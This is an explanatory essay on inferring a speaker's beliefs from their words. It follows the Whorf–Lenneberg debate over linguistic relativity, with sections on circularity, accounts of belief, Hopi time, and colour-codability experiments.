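# Inferring what a speaker believes from what they say: interpretation or experiment?

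## What lies between a person's words and their beliefs?

When a person says "The shop is shut", most listeners conclude that the speaker believes the shop is shut. People make such inferences all the time without noticing, and several disciplines depend on them. Anthropologists infer what a community believes from how its members talk, pollsters infer opinions from answers, and some researchers now try to work out what a language model (an AI system that continues text, like those behind chatbots) takes to be true from what it writes. In 1953 Eric Lenneberg objected that Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist who had compared English with Native American languages, inferred differences in thought directly from differences in language, and so assumed what he needed to show. Lenneberg wanted experiments instead. Researchers have disputed ever since whether experiments can replace interpretation,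 and how much interpretation the experiments themselves require.

In this dispute, "belief" has a broad meaning. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. A belief need not be a serious conviction, and the person need not be thinking about it at the moment. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. A listener uses a brief utterance as a sign of a belief that the speaker already held and will probably still hold tomorrow.

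What a person says is a usable sign of what they believe only once the listener has settled what the words mean as this speaker uses them, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the sentence reports a considered belief or is just something the speaker says out of habit.

The situation usually shows which meaning of a word a speaker intends, such as whether "shut" means "closed for business" or "with the door closed". But two people can use a word in the same way for years and still differ over what it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes Ani and Sanjay, who both say that salmon are fish, though only Ani thinks that whales are fish too. Philosophers disagree about whether the two share exactly the same belief about salmon. The problem is much worse with a wholly unfamiliar language, because the listener has to work out meaning and belief together.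 If a stranger points at a busy shop and says what seems to be the word for "shut", either the stranger is mistaken about the shop or the listener has misunderstood the word.

People can also hide what they believe. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but has every reason not to say so. Philosophers who treat readiness to assent as a sign of belief therefore add conditions, including that the person understands the language and wants to reveal their true opinion.

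Of the things that can separate a person's words from their beliefs, habit of speech is the easiest to overlook, because the speaker isn't lying and the words have their usual meaning. People who know that the Earth turns still talk of the sun going down. A small child says "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding what a doctor is. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, developing an example of Daniel Dennett's, suggests that at some point as the child comes to understand, it is best to say that the child "half" believes it. So there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether even an honest speaker believes what they say.

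Four people might say the same four words:

| Who says "The shop is shut" | What the words mean | Sincere? | Considered or habitual? | What the speaker believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour who has just tried the door | Closed for business | Yes | Considered | The shop is closed for business |
| An assistant who has pulled the door to against the cold | The door is closed | Yes | Considered | The door is closed and the shop is trading |
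| A father who does not want to buy sweets | Closed for business | No | Considered, as a lie | The shop is open |
| A man who has said it every Sunday for thirty years, and read last week that the shop now opens on Sundays | Closed for business | Yes | Habitual | The shop is open, once he stops to think |

People typically say what they believe when conditions favour sincerity. A listener has to infer the belief from the words, though the words may have other causes, and how safe the inference is depends on how often people would say the same thing without believing it. Suppose that, when asked, 90 in 100 neighbours who believed the shop shut would say so, and 2 in 100 who believed it open would also say it was shut. By Bayes' rule, hearing a neighbour say it is shut multiplies the odds that the neighbour believes it by 90/2, or 45. Among fathers with a child who wants sweets, the second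 figure might be 60 in 100, and the same words would then multiply the odds by only 1.5. Whatever the exact figures, the same sentence can be excellent evidence of a belief in one situation and nearly worthless in another.

This kind of reasoning, which infers what people think or believe from the content and form of what they say, is called the *interpretive method*. The *experimental method* infers it from how people respond, preferably nonverbally, when someone varies the conditions in a controlled way. A sceptic could run a crude experiment on the father by letting him run out of something he wants for himself, keeping everything else the same, and watching whether he walks to the shop.

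His walk would be *independent evidence* of a mental state, meaning evidence other than the words from which someone first inferred that state. Independent evidence can also be verbal. A customer who asks the assistant "Can I still buy milk?" will clear up the ambiguity of "shut", though the father, if asked the same question, may just lie again. Because evidence that closes one of the three gaps can leave another open, it helps to identify which gap a proposed check addresses.

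### Beliefs, concepts and habits of thought

Arguments about language and thought often conflate three things that can vary independently: what someone believes, which concepts they have, and how they habitually attend, remember and classify.

Chalmers uses an example about AI systems to separate concepts from beliefs. We can know that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system without knowing whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a neighbour who says the shop is shut and a passer-by who says it is not shut have the same concepts but opposite beliefs. A missing word also does not show that a speaker lacks the concept. The linguist Kaplan observes in *My language limits my thoughts* that English has everyday names for every finger but, among the toes, only for the big toe and the little toe. English speakers can still tell their middle toes apart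 easily.

Habits of thought also differ from beliefs. English speakers must mark the plural when they mention several dogs or chairs, but not when they mention mud. Speakers of Yucatec Maya, a language of south-eastern Mexico, never have to mark it, though they often choose to for animals. John Lucy, in *Methodological approaches in the study of linguistic relativity*, reasoned that English speakers should therefore be more alert than Yucatec speakers to the number of ordinary objects. He showed people a drawing of an everyday scene and asked which of several altered versions most resembled it. The versions included one with a change in the number of an animal, one with a change in the number of an object, and one with a change in the number of a material. English speakers always picked the version with the changed material, as though the other changes mattered more. Yucatec speakers divided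 their choices about evenly between the changed material and the changed object, and rarely picked the changed animal. The two groups differed in which changes they treated as important, but nothing here suggests that they would disagree about how many chairs were in the room, or that either lacked the idea of number.

Whorf and Lenneberg argued mainly about concepts and habits, and much less about particular beliefs. Whorf (1941), in *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language*, asks whether experience gives everyone substantially the same concepts of time, space and matter, or whether particular languages partly shape them. By "habitual thought" he meant not only grammar but also the "analogical and suggestive value" of linguistic patterns and the mutual influence between language and the rest of a culture. The experiments that Lenneberg and Roberts (1955) discuss in *The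 Language of Experience* concern memory and the ability to tell sounds apart. Two people could agree on every date in the calendar and still differ in their concepts of time or in these abilities.

The inference still goes from a fact about words to a state of mind, and the words could still have other explanations. Only the importance of each explanation changes. When the evidence is grammar, sincerity hardly matters, because speakers don't use the plural to deceive. Habit of speech matters a great deal, because speakers may use an obligatory plural out of habit without habitually paying attention to number, which is why Lucy needed his drawings.

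He was testing *linguistic relativity*, the thesis that speakers of different languages think differently because their languages differ. Lucy breaks it into two steps: the structure of a language embodies a particular interpretation of experience, and that interpretation then guides attention, classification, inference and memory even when the person is not speaking. The strong form of the thesis says that language fixes what its speakers are able to think, which makes it hard to explain how people invent things they have no word for yet, such as the telephone. The weak form says only that language influences thought. Wolff and Holmes (2010), in *Linguistic Relativity*, reviewed the research and found no support for the idea that language determines the basic categories of thought, but did find support for the idea that it can make some distinctions difficult to avoid. Research since then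 has continued to focus on fairly specific effects of that kind. Athanasopoulos (2025), in *Linguistic Relativity and Multilingualism*, surveys work on grammatical number, colour, grammatical gender, time and the perception of motion.

### Circularity

Russian has no single everyday word for blue. It has *goluboy* for lighter shades and *siniy* for darker ones. Suppose someone proposes, because of these two words, that Russian speakers think of the shades as two colours, and then cites the same two words as proof. Kaplan remarks that this is just another way of saying that Russian speakers speak Russian. The argument is *circular* because it uses the same fact about people's words both to propose a mental state and to confirm it. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Whorf?*, the psychologist Daniel Casasanto (2008) calls inferring cognitive differences from linguistic differences alone "hopelessly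 circular". He regards language as a good source of hypotheses about thought, but says researchers must test those hypotheses on something outside language.

Lenneberg and Roberts gave that demand a general form. A hypothesis should link some linguistic condition C to some nonlinguistic behaviour K, and researchers should accept it if K changes as C changes, provided they observe the two separately. Their own example shows that an experiment can be circular too. Suppose a researcher predicts that people hear differences between sounds more sharply at the boundary between two phonemes (the sounds that a language treats as distinct, like English *l* and *r*) than within one phoneme, and a test with pairs of sounds confirms it. Linguists usually decide where the boundaries lie partly by noting which sounds their informants can tell apart. In that case the listeners' discrimination was used to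 define C and then measured as K, so the prediction was bound to come true. Laboratory equipment does not solve this problem, but Lenneberg and Roberts thought that comparing speakers of different languages on the same series of artificial sounds could.

Critics also use "circular" for a different complaint. *Linguistic relativity* (Casasanto, 2016) reports the worry that people may silently use words to complete a supposedly nonlinguistic test. Unlike a circular argument, which contains no test, such a study does collect new evidence. The concern is that language may have contaminated that evidence, which calls for a better-designed test.

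By this definition, it is not circular for a listener to hear a neighbour say "The shop is shut" and conclude that the neighbour believes it. The inference goes only from words to belief. It would become circular if someone doubted the conclusion and the listener offered the same sentence again as support. An interpreter who also predicts that the neighbour will now drive to the next village for milk risks being proved wrong in much the way an experimenter does. Critics of interpretation sometimes overstate their case by writing as though the method could only repeat itself.

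### Three accounts of belief

How far such a prediction can settle what a speaker believes depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have given three main answers that are relevant here.

The first, representationalism, treats a belief as a stored internal state. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, forgets about it for days, and then brings it up when a video about molluscs comes on. On this view, something in Kai's head represented the fact all along and helped to cause the remark. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the view, writes in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant one in recent academic philosophy. His own view, dispositionalism, treats a belief as a set of tendencies to act and react. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he writes that to believe there is beer in the fridge is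 to be disposed to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, to feel surprise on finding none, and so on. The third account, interpretationism, holds that to have a belief is to behave in ways that the best interpretation explains by that belief. Its best-known defenders are Dennett and Donald Davidson. Suppose Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and lays in provisions. Attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of the whole pattern, and Dennett thinks that is all her having the belief consists in.

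Suppose a man says every Sunday that the shop is shut. For a representationalist, whether he believes it depends on what he has stored and how his mind uses it, and his remark is evidence that may mislead. An experiment could in principle get closer to the stored state than his words do, but the experimenter would still have to show that the state guides his reasoning and planning as a belief does. For a dispositionalist, his remark is one manifestation of his tendencies, and what he does when he finds the milk jug empty is another. If the two conflict, he may be a mixed case, with no further fact about what he believes for a better experiment to find.

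On the interpretationist account, an experiment provides more behaviour to interpret. What the man does when the milk runs out counts towards his belief only as part of an interpretation that also covers his wants and his other beliefs. Actions need this kind of interpretation as much as speech does. A person who goes out in heavy cloud without an umbrella may expect no rain, or may expect it and like getting wet. So an experiment can add data, sometimes decisive data, and can show that an earlier interpretation was poor. It cannot replace interpretation, because on this account there is no belief for it to detect apart from what the best interpretation assigns.

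Many philosophers find that consequence hard to accept. Dennett admits that, on his view, a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it were the simple way to predict its moves. He and Davidson also accept that two incompatible interpretations of a person may sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which one gives the person's real belief.

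## How did Whorf infer thought from translation, and what did Lenneberg object to?

Whorf often started from a *gloss*, which gives a literal equivalent for each part of a foreign expression, whereas an ordinary translation gives what a speaker of the target language would say in the same situation. He compared glosses with ordinary English sentences and treated the difference between them as a difference between two ways of thinking.

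Whorf's best-known example comes from *Languages and Logic*, a 1941 magazine article. An English speaker might say "It is a dripping spring". According to Whorf, Apache speakers build their sentence on a verb that means to be white or clear, with a prefix for downward motion and another element that means both "water" and "spring". He joined the English meanings of these parts into "As water, or springs, whiteness moves downward", and commented, "How utterly unlike our way of thinking!"

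Whorf took a sentence that Apache speakers use to describe an ordinary sight, split it into parts, translated each part into English, and put the English words together. The result sounds strange in English, and he concluded that the Apache view the world in an equally strange way. He used no evidence about Apache speakers' behavior other than their speech.

In a drawing published in 1940, Whorf applied the same procedure to Shawnee, another Native American language. He compared how English and Shawnee speakers report cleaning a gun, and his caption calls the parts of the two sentences "isolates of meaning (thoughts)". If the parts of a sentence are thoughts, then showing that two sentences have different parts is enough to show that their speakers have different thoughts.

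Other writers continued to infer thought from translation. In 1969 the psychologist Paul Kolers, in *It Loses Something in the Translation*, wrote that where an American says "I am hungry", a Navajo says "Hunger is killing me". He thought one could "only suppose" that the Navajo sees hunger as an outside force directed at him. A drowning Navajo would say "Water is killing me", which Kolers took to describe a murder. But English speakers say "My feet are killing me" without meaning that their feet intend to harm them.

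The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism* reconstructs Whorf as holding that people must use language in order to think, and that linguists had discovered how differently languages are built. If both claims are true, differences in thought seem to follow without any further study of the speakers. Whorf therefore presented relativity as a finding of linguistics rather than a hypothesis that still had to be tested.

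### Hopi time

Whorf's argument about Hopi, a language of Arizona, is far more elaborate. After working out how Hopi speakers form plurals, Whorf realised he still did not know how they used them, and he spent nearly two more years finding out. He compared Hopi with "Standard Average European", his single grouping of English, French, German and most neighbouring languages.

English speakers say "ten men" and also "ten days". Ten men can stand together, but people experience only one day at a time and have to remember or imagine the other nine. Whorf argued that because English uses the same plural for both, its speakers come to picture a stretch of time as a set of similar units, "like a row of bottles". He reported that Hopi speakers use plurals and ordinary counting numbers only for things that can form a group. For days they use "first", "second" and "third", so "They stayed ten days"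 becomes "They left after the tenth day".

He found the same contrast elsewhere in the two languages. English speakers say "a moment of time" on the pattern of "a bottle of milk", as though time were a substance in a container. Hopi speakers say "a water" where English speakers say "a glass of water", so they have no such pattern to extend to time. Their words for "summer" and "morning" are a kind of adverb, and they do not say that summer is hot, because summer is *when* it is hot. Their verbs have no past, present and future tenses, but show whether the speaker is reporting something, expecting it, or stating what generally holds. Hopi speakers also do not use words for space to describe time, whereas English speakers call a meeting "long".

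Whorf concluded from all these patterns that Europeans think of time as a length that they can divide and measure, while the Hopi think of it as everything "getting later". He then looked for signs of this in how the Hopi live. In his account, the Hopi think of each day as the same man coming back, rather than a different man each time, so how one treats him now can affect his later visits. Whorf thought this explained why the Hopi emphasize preparation so much. An official called the Crier Chief announces events in advance, people direct prayers and good wishes at the growing crops, and dancers repeat one short step thousands of times in the belief that its effect accumulates.

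Whorf thought, by contrast, that people probably perceive space in much the same way whatever language they speak. He cited laboratory experiments on vision by the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see shapes and groups. So he was willing to let experiments decide a question of this kind when he knew of any.

### What a gloss leaves out

In March 1953 a conference met in Chicago to discuss Whorf's work, which had recently been reprinted. Lenneberg, then a doctoral student at Harvard, took part, and later that year he published a paper on the logic of research like Whorf's. He noted that other scholars, including the anthropologists Dorothy Lee and Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, also inferred thought directly from language.

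One of Lenneberg's objections was that a gloss gives what the parts of an expression mean elsewhere, which need not be what the whole expression means to the people who use it. A foreign linguist who followed Whorf's procedure would split the English word *breakfast* into "break" and "fast" and report that English speakers regard the meal as the end of a period of abstinence, though few of them do. Steven Pinker, in *The Language Instinct* (1994), mocked the procedure by glossing "He walks" as "As solitary masculinity, leggedness proceeds". Wacewicz, in *Language and Thinking*, questions how soundly Pinker argued against Whorf, but this example does not depend on the rest of Pinker's case, because any English speaker can confirm that they think no such thing.

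Whorf's inferences about Hopi thought can depend on which English word he chooses as a translation. To support his account of Hopi preparation, he points out that the Hopi word for "crop", *natwani*, comes from a verb meaning "prepare", so that a crop is "the prepared". He adds in a footnote that the word could also be translated as "the practiced-upon" or "the tried-for". If he had used "the tried-for" in the main text, the same word might have suggested that the Hopi regard farming as a gamble.

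Glossing also fits badly with what Whorf believed about language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Whorfianism quotes him as saying that sentences, not words, are "the essence of speech", and that no word has an exact meaning. If so, an English equivalent for each part of an Apache sentence is a poor guide to what the sentence means. The philosopher Donald Davidson later remarked that Whorf had to use English to convey what Hopi speakers say. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the two languages are very far apart.

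The objection to glosses does not refute everything Whorf wrote. English speakers have mostly forgotten the fast in *breakfast*, but they still treat time as a quantity that they can spend, save, waste and run out of. When someone invents a new phrase on the same pattern, other people understand it at once. Speakers keep extending the pattern, so it is at least still in use as a way of talking. Whorf's argument about time rests largely on such patterns, while his argument about the Apache spring rests on the parts of one sentence.

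### From different languages to different minds

Even a fair gloss shows only that two languages differ, and Lenneberg insisted that a difference between languages does not establish a difference between minds. Travellers once made the mistake of inferring one from the other. Because the Hanunóo, a people of the Philippines, use the same colour name for a lemon and a blade of grass, visitors reported that they were colour-blind. Kolers relates that the anthropologist H. C. Conklin found they were not. Their colour words sort things by wetness and lightness, so fresh, light-coloured things share one name and dark, dried-up things share another. Kolers sensibly concluded that people who class two things together can still see that they differ, but he did not apply this to his own example of the hungry Navajo.

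Someone who agrees with Whorf that people must use language to think could reply that the objection begs the question by treating language and thought as separate things that might not match. Lenneberg anticipated this reply in a note, where he wrote that in calling language a vehicle of communication he was not denying that language and knowledge might be indistinguishable, and that he took no position on the matter.

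Lenneberg didn't need to decide whether people think in their own language, as Whorf assumed, because the Apache example fails even if they do. A person who thinks "time for breakfast" in English words is not thinking about a fast. An interpreter still has to know what the words mean to that person, whether they are spoken aloud or silently. Whorf's premise would make his claims about broad patterns easier to defend, since someone who always thought in Hopi would at least always use the Hopi way of counting days. But Whorf would still have to show that the way of counting affects anything else the person does.

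### The charge of circularity

An argument from language to thought is circular by Lenneberg's standard unless it offers nonlinguistic facts that were observed separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Linguistic Relativity Hypothesis* finds the same fault in much of the later literature.

Apache speakers might see a spring as whiteness in motion, or they might see it much as English speakers do and have a grammar that puts the sentence together differently. Both hypotheses predict the sentence that Whorf recorded, so by Bayes' rule it hardly changes the odds between them. Ten more Apache sentences built the same way would not help, for the same reason. Telling the hypotheses apart requires evidence that they predict differently, such as which of two pictures of a spring an Apache speaker will later remember better.

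The charge of circularity is fair against *Languages and Logic*, where the gloss is both Whorf's reason for suspecting an unfamiliar way of thinking and his only evidence for it. The charge is weaker against his essay on habitual thought, because there he cites people's behavior.

### Fires and ceremonies

Whorf worked for a fire insurance company and had analysed many hundreds of reports of how fires began. He found that people took great care around "gasoline drums" but smoked and threw away cigarette stubs around "empty gasoline drums", which may be more dangerous because they contain explosive vapour. "Empty" can mean that a container lacks its usual contents, or it can mean "null" or "inert". Whorf thought people called the drums empty in the first sense but behaved as though they were empty in the second. At one plant, workers let flames reach an insulating material they called "spun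 limestone", presumably because stone does not burn. Acid fumes had turned part of it into a compound that gives off flammable acetone when heated, and the insulation caught fire.

Whorf did have evidence from outside language, such as the cigarette stubs, but it is unclear what that evidence shows. Because vapour is invisible, a worker might see nothing in a drum and conclude that it is harmless. That belief would explain both why the worker calls the drum empty and why the worker smokes beside it. The fire at the limestone plant greatly surprised everyone, but it would have surprised anyone who recognised limestone and did not know the chemistry, whatever name the plant used. To show that the word itself made a difference, Whorf needed to find workers who dealt with the same drums under another name, such as "vapour drums", and were more careful.

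Whorf's sample is also biased, because he took his cases from an insurer's files, which record fires. Many workers may have talked about empty drums and still kept their cigarettes away from them, but nobody would have written a report about that. In one case, Whorf seems to have supplied the words himself. A watchman flipped a switch and unknowingly turned on an electric heater with a coat hanging over it. Whorf writes that the man "verbalized" this as "turning on the light", but mentions nobody who heard him say so. And since all the stories are about people using English terms, they could at most show that words influence those who use them, not that speakers of two languages think differently.

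Whorf also supplies a rival explanation for the evidence from Hopi ceremonies. Late in the essay he describes the Hopi as farmers with poor soil and little rain, cut off by geography and hostile nomads, who could raise crops only through perseverance, cooperation and extensive preparation. People in that position might well prepare a great deal whatever the grammar of their language. Whorf thought these conditions and the language had shaped each other over a long history. If he was right, we cannot tell from the preparations how much the language contributed.

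Whorf mentioned a comparison that might have helped separate the effects of language from those of way of life, but he took it no further than a footnote. He noted that Hopi and Ute, the language of another Native American people, are about as similar as English and German, although their speakers live differently. He used the pair to show that there is no simple correlation between language and culture. Finding that the Ute treated time as the Hopi did, despite living differently, would have favoured an explanation from language.

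### What would have counted against him?

Lenneberg and the anthropologist John Roberts made a broader objection in their 1955 manuscript. They acknowledged that almost everyone in the field was indebted to Whorf and to the German philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who had also treated the analysis of language as a direct route to thought. But they complained that neither Whorf nor Cassirer had provided a "criterion of relevance", a general statement of which kinds of behaviour should go with which features of language. Without one, readers could not tell why the two men had picked the facts they cited, or whether any facts could have proved them wrong.

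To show where this leads, Lenneberg and Roberts made up a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that language is related to national character. They gave three examples: Japanese has harsh sounds, and the Japanese favour harsh discipline; German has complicated sentences, and Germans have complicated philosophical thoughts; English has many words of one syllable, and its speakers are concise and thrifty. Harsh sounds, complicated sentences and short words have nothing in common except that they all belong to language, so no single quality varies from one case to the next. Lenneberg and Roberts concluded that the examples, which appear to be three successful tests of one hypothesis, are three separate guesses that nobody has confirmed.

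This parody is unfair to Whorf's treatment of language, because he compared what two languages do with the same things, such as days, seasons and quantities of water, and a reader can say exactly how they differ. It is fairly accurate about his treatment of behaviour. Whorf connects the European way of talking about time with bookkeeping, calendars, archaeology, hourly wages, insurance premiums and the love of speed. He connects the European habit of describing other things in terms of space with gesturing, sculpture, sport and opera. He explains carelessness with cigarettes in two ways, first by the word "empty" and later by a picture of time as an evenly marked tape measure, which lulls people into expecting that nothing unusual will happen. With so many possible connections, he could probably have found some in any society.

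Whorf also noticed Hopi expressions that did not fit his account. The Hopi word for "long" in time seems to share a root with a word for "large" in space, and the word for "year" can take an ending that means "at", as words for places do. Whorf dismissed the traces of spatial language as "few and exceptional", and suggested that the ending was left over from an earlier stage of the language or copied from English. He may have been right each time, but he never said how many exceptions would count against his account.

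Whorf also admitted that nobody could infer the existence of Crier Chiefs from the lack of tenses in Hopi, or the lack of tenses from the Crier Chiefs. He concluded that there are "connections but not correlations" between a language and its speakers' culture. This concession lets him avoid the crudest version of the thesis, but it also means that his theory would not have had to change if the Hopi had had no Crier Chiefs.

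His sympathisers were no more definite. The linguist Harry Hoijer coined the name "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis", after Whorf and his teacher Edward Sapir, for the 1953 conference. Hoijer said he would clarify the hypothesis, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Whorfianism, he never stated it.

It may seem harsh to demand a criterion of relevance from someone exploring a new subject, since people often find a good question by collecting suggestive cases. Whorf says he had not clearly formulated the problem when he began his Hopi research, and Lenneberg and Roberts would have had little to complain about if he had offered the essay as a source of hypotheses. But he wrote "I think the answer is clear" about whether Newtonian ideas of space, time and matter come from intuition or from language and culture.

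### Was Whorf right about Hopi?

These objections would hold even if Whorf had described Hopi perfectly, but Ekkehart Malotki, a linguist who worked with Hopi speakers, argued in *Hopi Time* (1983) that he had not. Malotki recorded Hopi words for units of time, spatial expressions that Hopi speakers apply to time, and a verb ending that he analysed as a future tense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on linguistic relativity says that research by Malotki and others suggests Whorf's more dramatic claims were false.

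The disagreement about tense is partly about classification. Whorf knew that Hopi verbs have a form for what the speaker expects, and he noted that it corresponds to the English future. Whether to call it a tense depends on how one interprets Hopi speakers' use of it. The disagreement about spatial language is more straightforward. Whorf wrote that the use of space terms where no space is involved is "NOT THERE" in Hopi, and a good collection of counterexamples would refute that claim.

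Malotki disputed Whorf's claims about the language, while Lenneberg objected that Whorf had not properly tested his claims about its speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Whorfianism points out that either part of Whorf's thesis can be false while the other is true.

For the same reason, Malotki's findings do not establish how the Hopi think about time. A critic who argued that they must think of it as English speakers do, because they have similar expressions for it, would be inferring thought from language just as Whorf had. The critic would have a somewhat stronger case, because people who use a word for a unit of time correctly must be able to recognise such units, while people who lack a word may still have the idea. But the words would not show whether Hopi speakers usually picture time as a length, any more than "breakfast" shows what English speakers usually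 picture in the morning.

### What Whorf and Lenneberg agreed on

In another note to his 1953 paper, Lenneberg wrote that his own proposal did not differ in principle from things Whorf had occasionally suggested, and that they differed in how they tried to substantiate their hypotheses. Whorf's defenders can accept nearly all of that. Lucy (2005), in *Through the Window of Language*, concedes the "anecdotal quality" of Whorf's evidence about thought but defends his starting point. Whorf compared a whole pattern of number marking in English and Hopi before asking how it might affect speakers. Researchers who start from a topic such as colour usually describe it in terms from their own language or science, and can end up grading other languages by how closely they match that description.

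Lucy's work on Yucatec Maya shows how a gloss can be useful without being the whole argument. Yucatec speakers cannot just say "one candle". They have to add a word that usually indicates shape or material, as in "one long-thin *kib'*". Lucy thinks "wax" is a better gloss for *kib'* here than "candle", although speakers routinely use the word on its own to mean a candle. Someone following Whorf's Apache procedure could have stopped at "one long-thin wax" and concluded that Yucatec speakers experience the world as shapeless stuff.

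Lucy instead predicted that Yucatec speakers would pay more attention than English speakers to what a thing is made of, and less to its shape. He showed twelve speakers of each language fifteen sets of three familiar objects. In one set, people had to say whether a plastic comb with a handle was more like a wooden comb with a handle or a plastic comb without one. English speakers chose the object made of the same material 23% of the time, and Yucatec speakers chose it far more often.

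There were only twelve people in each group, and the groups differ in much besides grammar, so the result does not prove that the grammar caused the preference. But Lucy's prediction would have failed if the Yucatec speakers had chosen by shape. Whorf's reading of the Apache sentence could not have failed in this way, because he made no prediction about what an Apache speaker standing in front of a spring would notice, remember or do.

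## What did Lenneberg and his colleagues test instead, and what did they find?

Lenneberg and Roberts gave an example of a study that checks whether a nonlinguistic behaviour K changes with a linguistic condition C. It was an experiment that the psychologists Miller and Selfridge published in 1950, using lists of ten to fifty words. Some lists were made of words drawn at random from a dictionary. Others followed English habits more and more closely, first in how often each word occurred, then in which words occurred together, and so on up to ordinary prose. Listeners heard each list once and tried to repeat it. They remembered more of the lists that were more like English, but the improvement nearly stopped once the lists followed English habits over stretches of four or five words, even though those lists were still nonsense.

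Here C is how closely a list resembles English, and K is how much of it people recall. Lenneberg and Roberts counted reciting the words as nonlinguistic behaviour because the listeners were only parroting them, though a stricter critic could disagree.

Miller and Selfridge could vary C while keeping their listeners' language and culture the same, so differences in upbringing could not explain the result. Lenneberg and Roberts saw this as a great advantage of testing within one language. A researcher can then repeat the test in another language to check that the link between C and K is not peculiar to English. The second test can use different materials, such as strings of speech sounds in a language that does not divide neatly into words, because the researcher compares the strength of the link, not the lists themselves.

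Most of Whorf's hypotheses concerned a whole language. To test a hypothesis of this kind, English and Hopi each provide only one value of C, so the researcher has to compare speakers who also differ in age, schooling and way of life. Lenneberg and Roberts accepted that such comparisons were sometimes unavoidable and proposed three criteria for choosing what to compare.

### Why they chose colour

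Their first criterion, universality, required that the things the words refer to exist in every culture. Researchers can't usefully compare words for "meat-pie" in a culture that has no meat pies. Time meets this criterion because everyone experiences it. Lenneberg and Roberts suggested playing people a sequence of intervals of different lengths and asking them to reproduce it by pressing buttons. Comparing speakers of a language that has many words for time with speakers of one that has none would have tested a claim like Whorf's much better than describing Hopi ceremonies.

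They also required the languages to differ, because otherwise the test could not support the hypothesis. If two languages had exactly equivalent words for time, equal scores on the button test would not be evidence about language, because human biology might explain them. Unequal scores would suggest that something other than language was responsible.

Their last criterion, simplicity, concerns how many measurements it takes to describe the things words refer to. Lenneberg and Roberts explained it by comparing a wristwatch with a hog. If everything cost the same per pound, a buyer could compare the two by weight alone. Someone shipping them to another suburb would also need to know their volume, how carefully to handle them and how much air each needs. Comparing them in every respect would be practically impossible, and absurd. A word like "justice" has the same problem, because describing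 all the actions that people call just would take a huge number of measurements.

Words for basic sensations meet all three criteria best, and colour was especially convenient to study. Psychologists could already specify any colour by its hue, brightness and saturation (roughly, how vivid it is), and the Munsell Color Company sold more than a thousand standard samples, spaced so that the steps between them look equal.

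### Measuring how easy a colour is to name

Roger Brown, a psychologist at Harvard, worked with Lenneberg on the first colour experiment. In *A study in language and cognition*, Brown and Lenneberg (1954) tested whether English speakers recognise a colour more easily when English has a good name for it. They measured each colour's *codability*, which is how easily, briefly and uniformly speakers of a language name it. Speakers can tell each other about a colour efficiently if they all call it "yellow", but not if some call it "teal" and others "turquoise" or "greenish blue".

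Researchers can measure the uniformity of naming by showing the same colours to several people and counting how often they agree. Lenneberg and Roberts recommended at least ten namers. They also wanted each namer to see the whole set of colours first, because someone who has to distinguish only three colours may say "red" for what they would otherwise call "dusty rose". The figures in this example are invented:

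| Colour | Names from ten people | Share giving the commonest name | Pairs of people who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yellow 8, gold 1, lemon 1 | 0.8 | 28 of 45 (0.62) |
| B | blue-green 3, turquoise 2, teal 2, aqua 1, green 1, dark blue 1 | 0.3 | 5 of 45 (0.11) |
| C | pink 5, salmon 5 | 0.5 | 20 of 45 (0.44) |
| D | pink 5, and five other names once each | 0.5 | 10 of 45 (0.22) |

Ten people make 45 pairs, and the eight who say "yellow" make 28 pairs that agree. Colour A is much more codable than colour B on either measure. Colours C and D tie if we count only the most common name, but C scores much higher if we count agreeing pairs.

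Whoever counts the answers also has to decide when two of them are the same name. Lenneberg and Roberts treated "light green" as a separate name because most people used it consistently, but discounted "smoke gray" because few did. When John Lucy and Richard Shweder later scored similar answers for *Whorf and His Critics* (1979), they had to decide whether "army green" and "military green" were the same, and whether "pea-soup green" contained one modifier or two. So even measuring C takes some interpretation of what people say, though only a modest amount. Anyone who disagrees with the scoring can redo it and see whether the result changes.

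Lenneberg's 1953 outline lists eleven codable colours and eleven that are hard to name. It also answers the objection that people might remember codable colours better just because they see them more often. When Lenneberg looked around him, he found that most colours in an ordinary environment are hard to name.

Lenneberg outlined a recognition task in which people saw four colours together for two seconds, waited thirty seconds, and then had to find the four on a chart of 120 numbered colours. Nobody asked them to name anything. According to Lenneberg and Roberts, the results fully supported the hypothesis that people recognise colours better when they can name them more accurately.

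This argument is not circular, because the naming and recognition scores came from separate tasks and could have been unrelated. But a link between them doesn't show which causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

### From agreeing on a name to getting a colour across

Later researchers got inconsistent results when they used different colours. In 1964 Lantz and Stefflre suggested that the inconsistency came from how their predecessors had measured codability. Two people may both call a colour "green" and still be unable to tell each other which green they mean. Lantz and Stefflre therefore measured *communication accuracy*, by asking some people to describe colours and scoring how well others could use the descriptions to pick those colours out of the set. They thought of remembering a colour as sending oneself a message to read later.

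They compared their measure with agreement on names and with brevity, using Brown and Lenneberg's colours and a second set of paler ones. Lucy and Shweder reproduce the correlations between each measure and recognition. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.

| Colours | Measure | One colour, 5-second wait | Four colours, 5-second wait | Four colours, 30-second wait |
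|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Agreement on names | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Brevity | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Communication accuracy | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Paler set | Agreement on names | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Paler set | Brevity | −0.29 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
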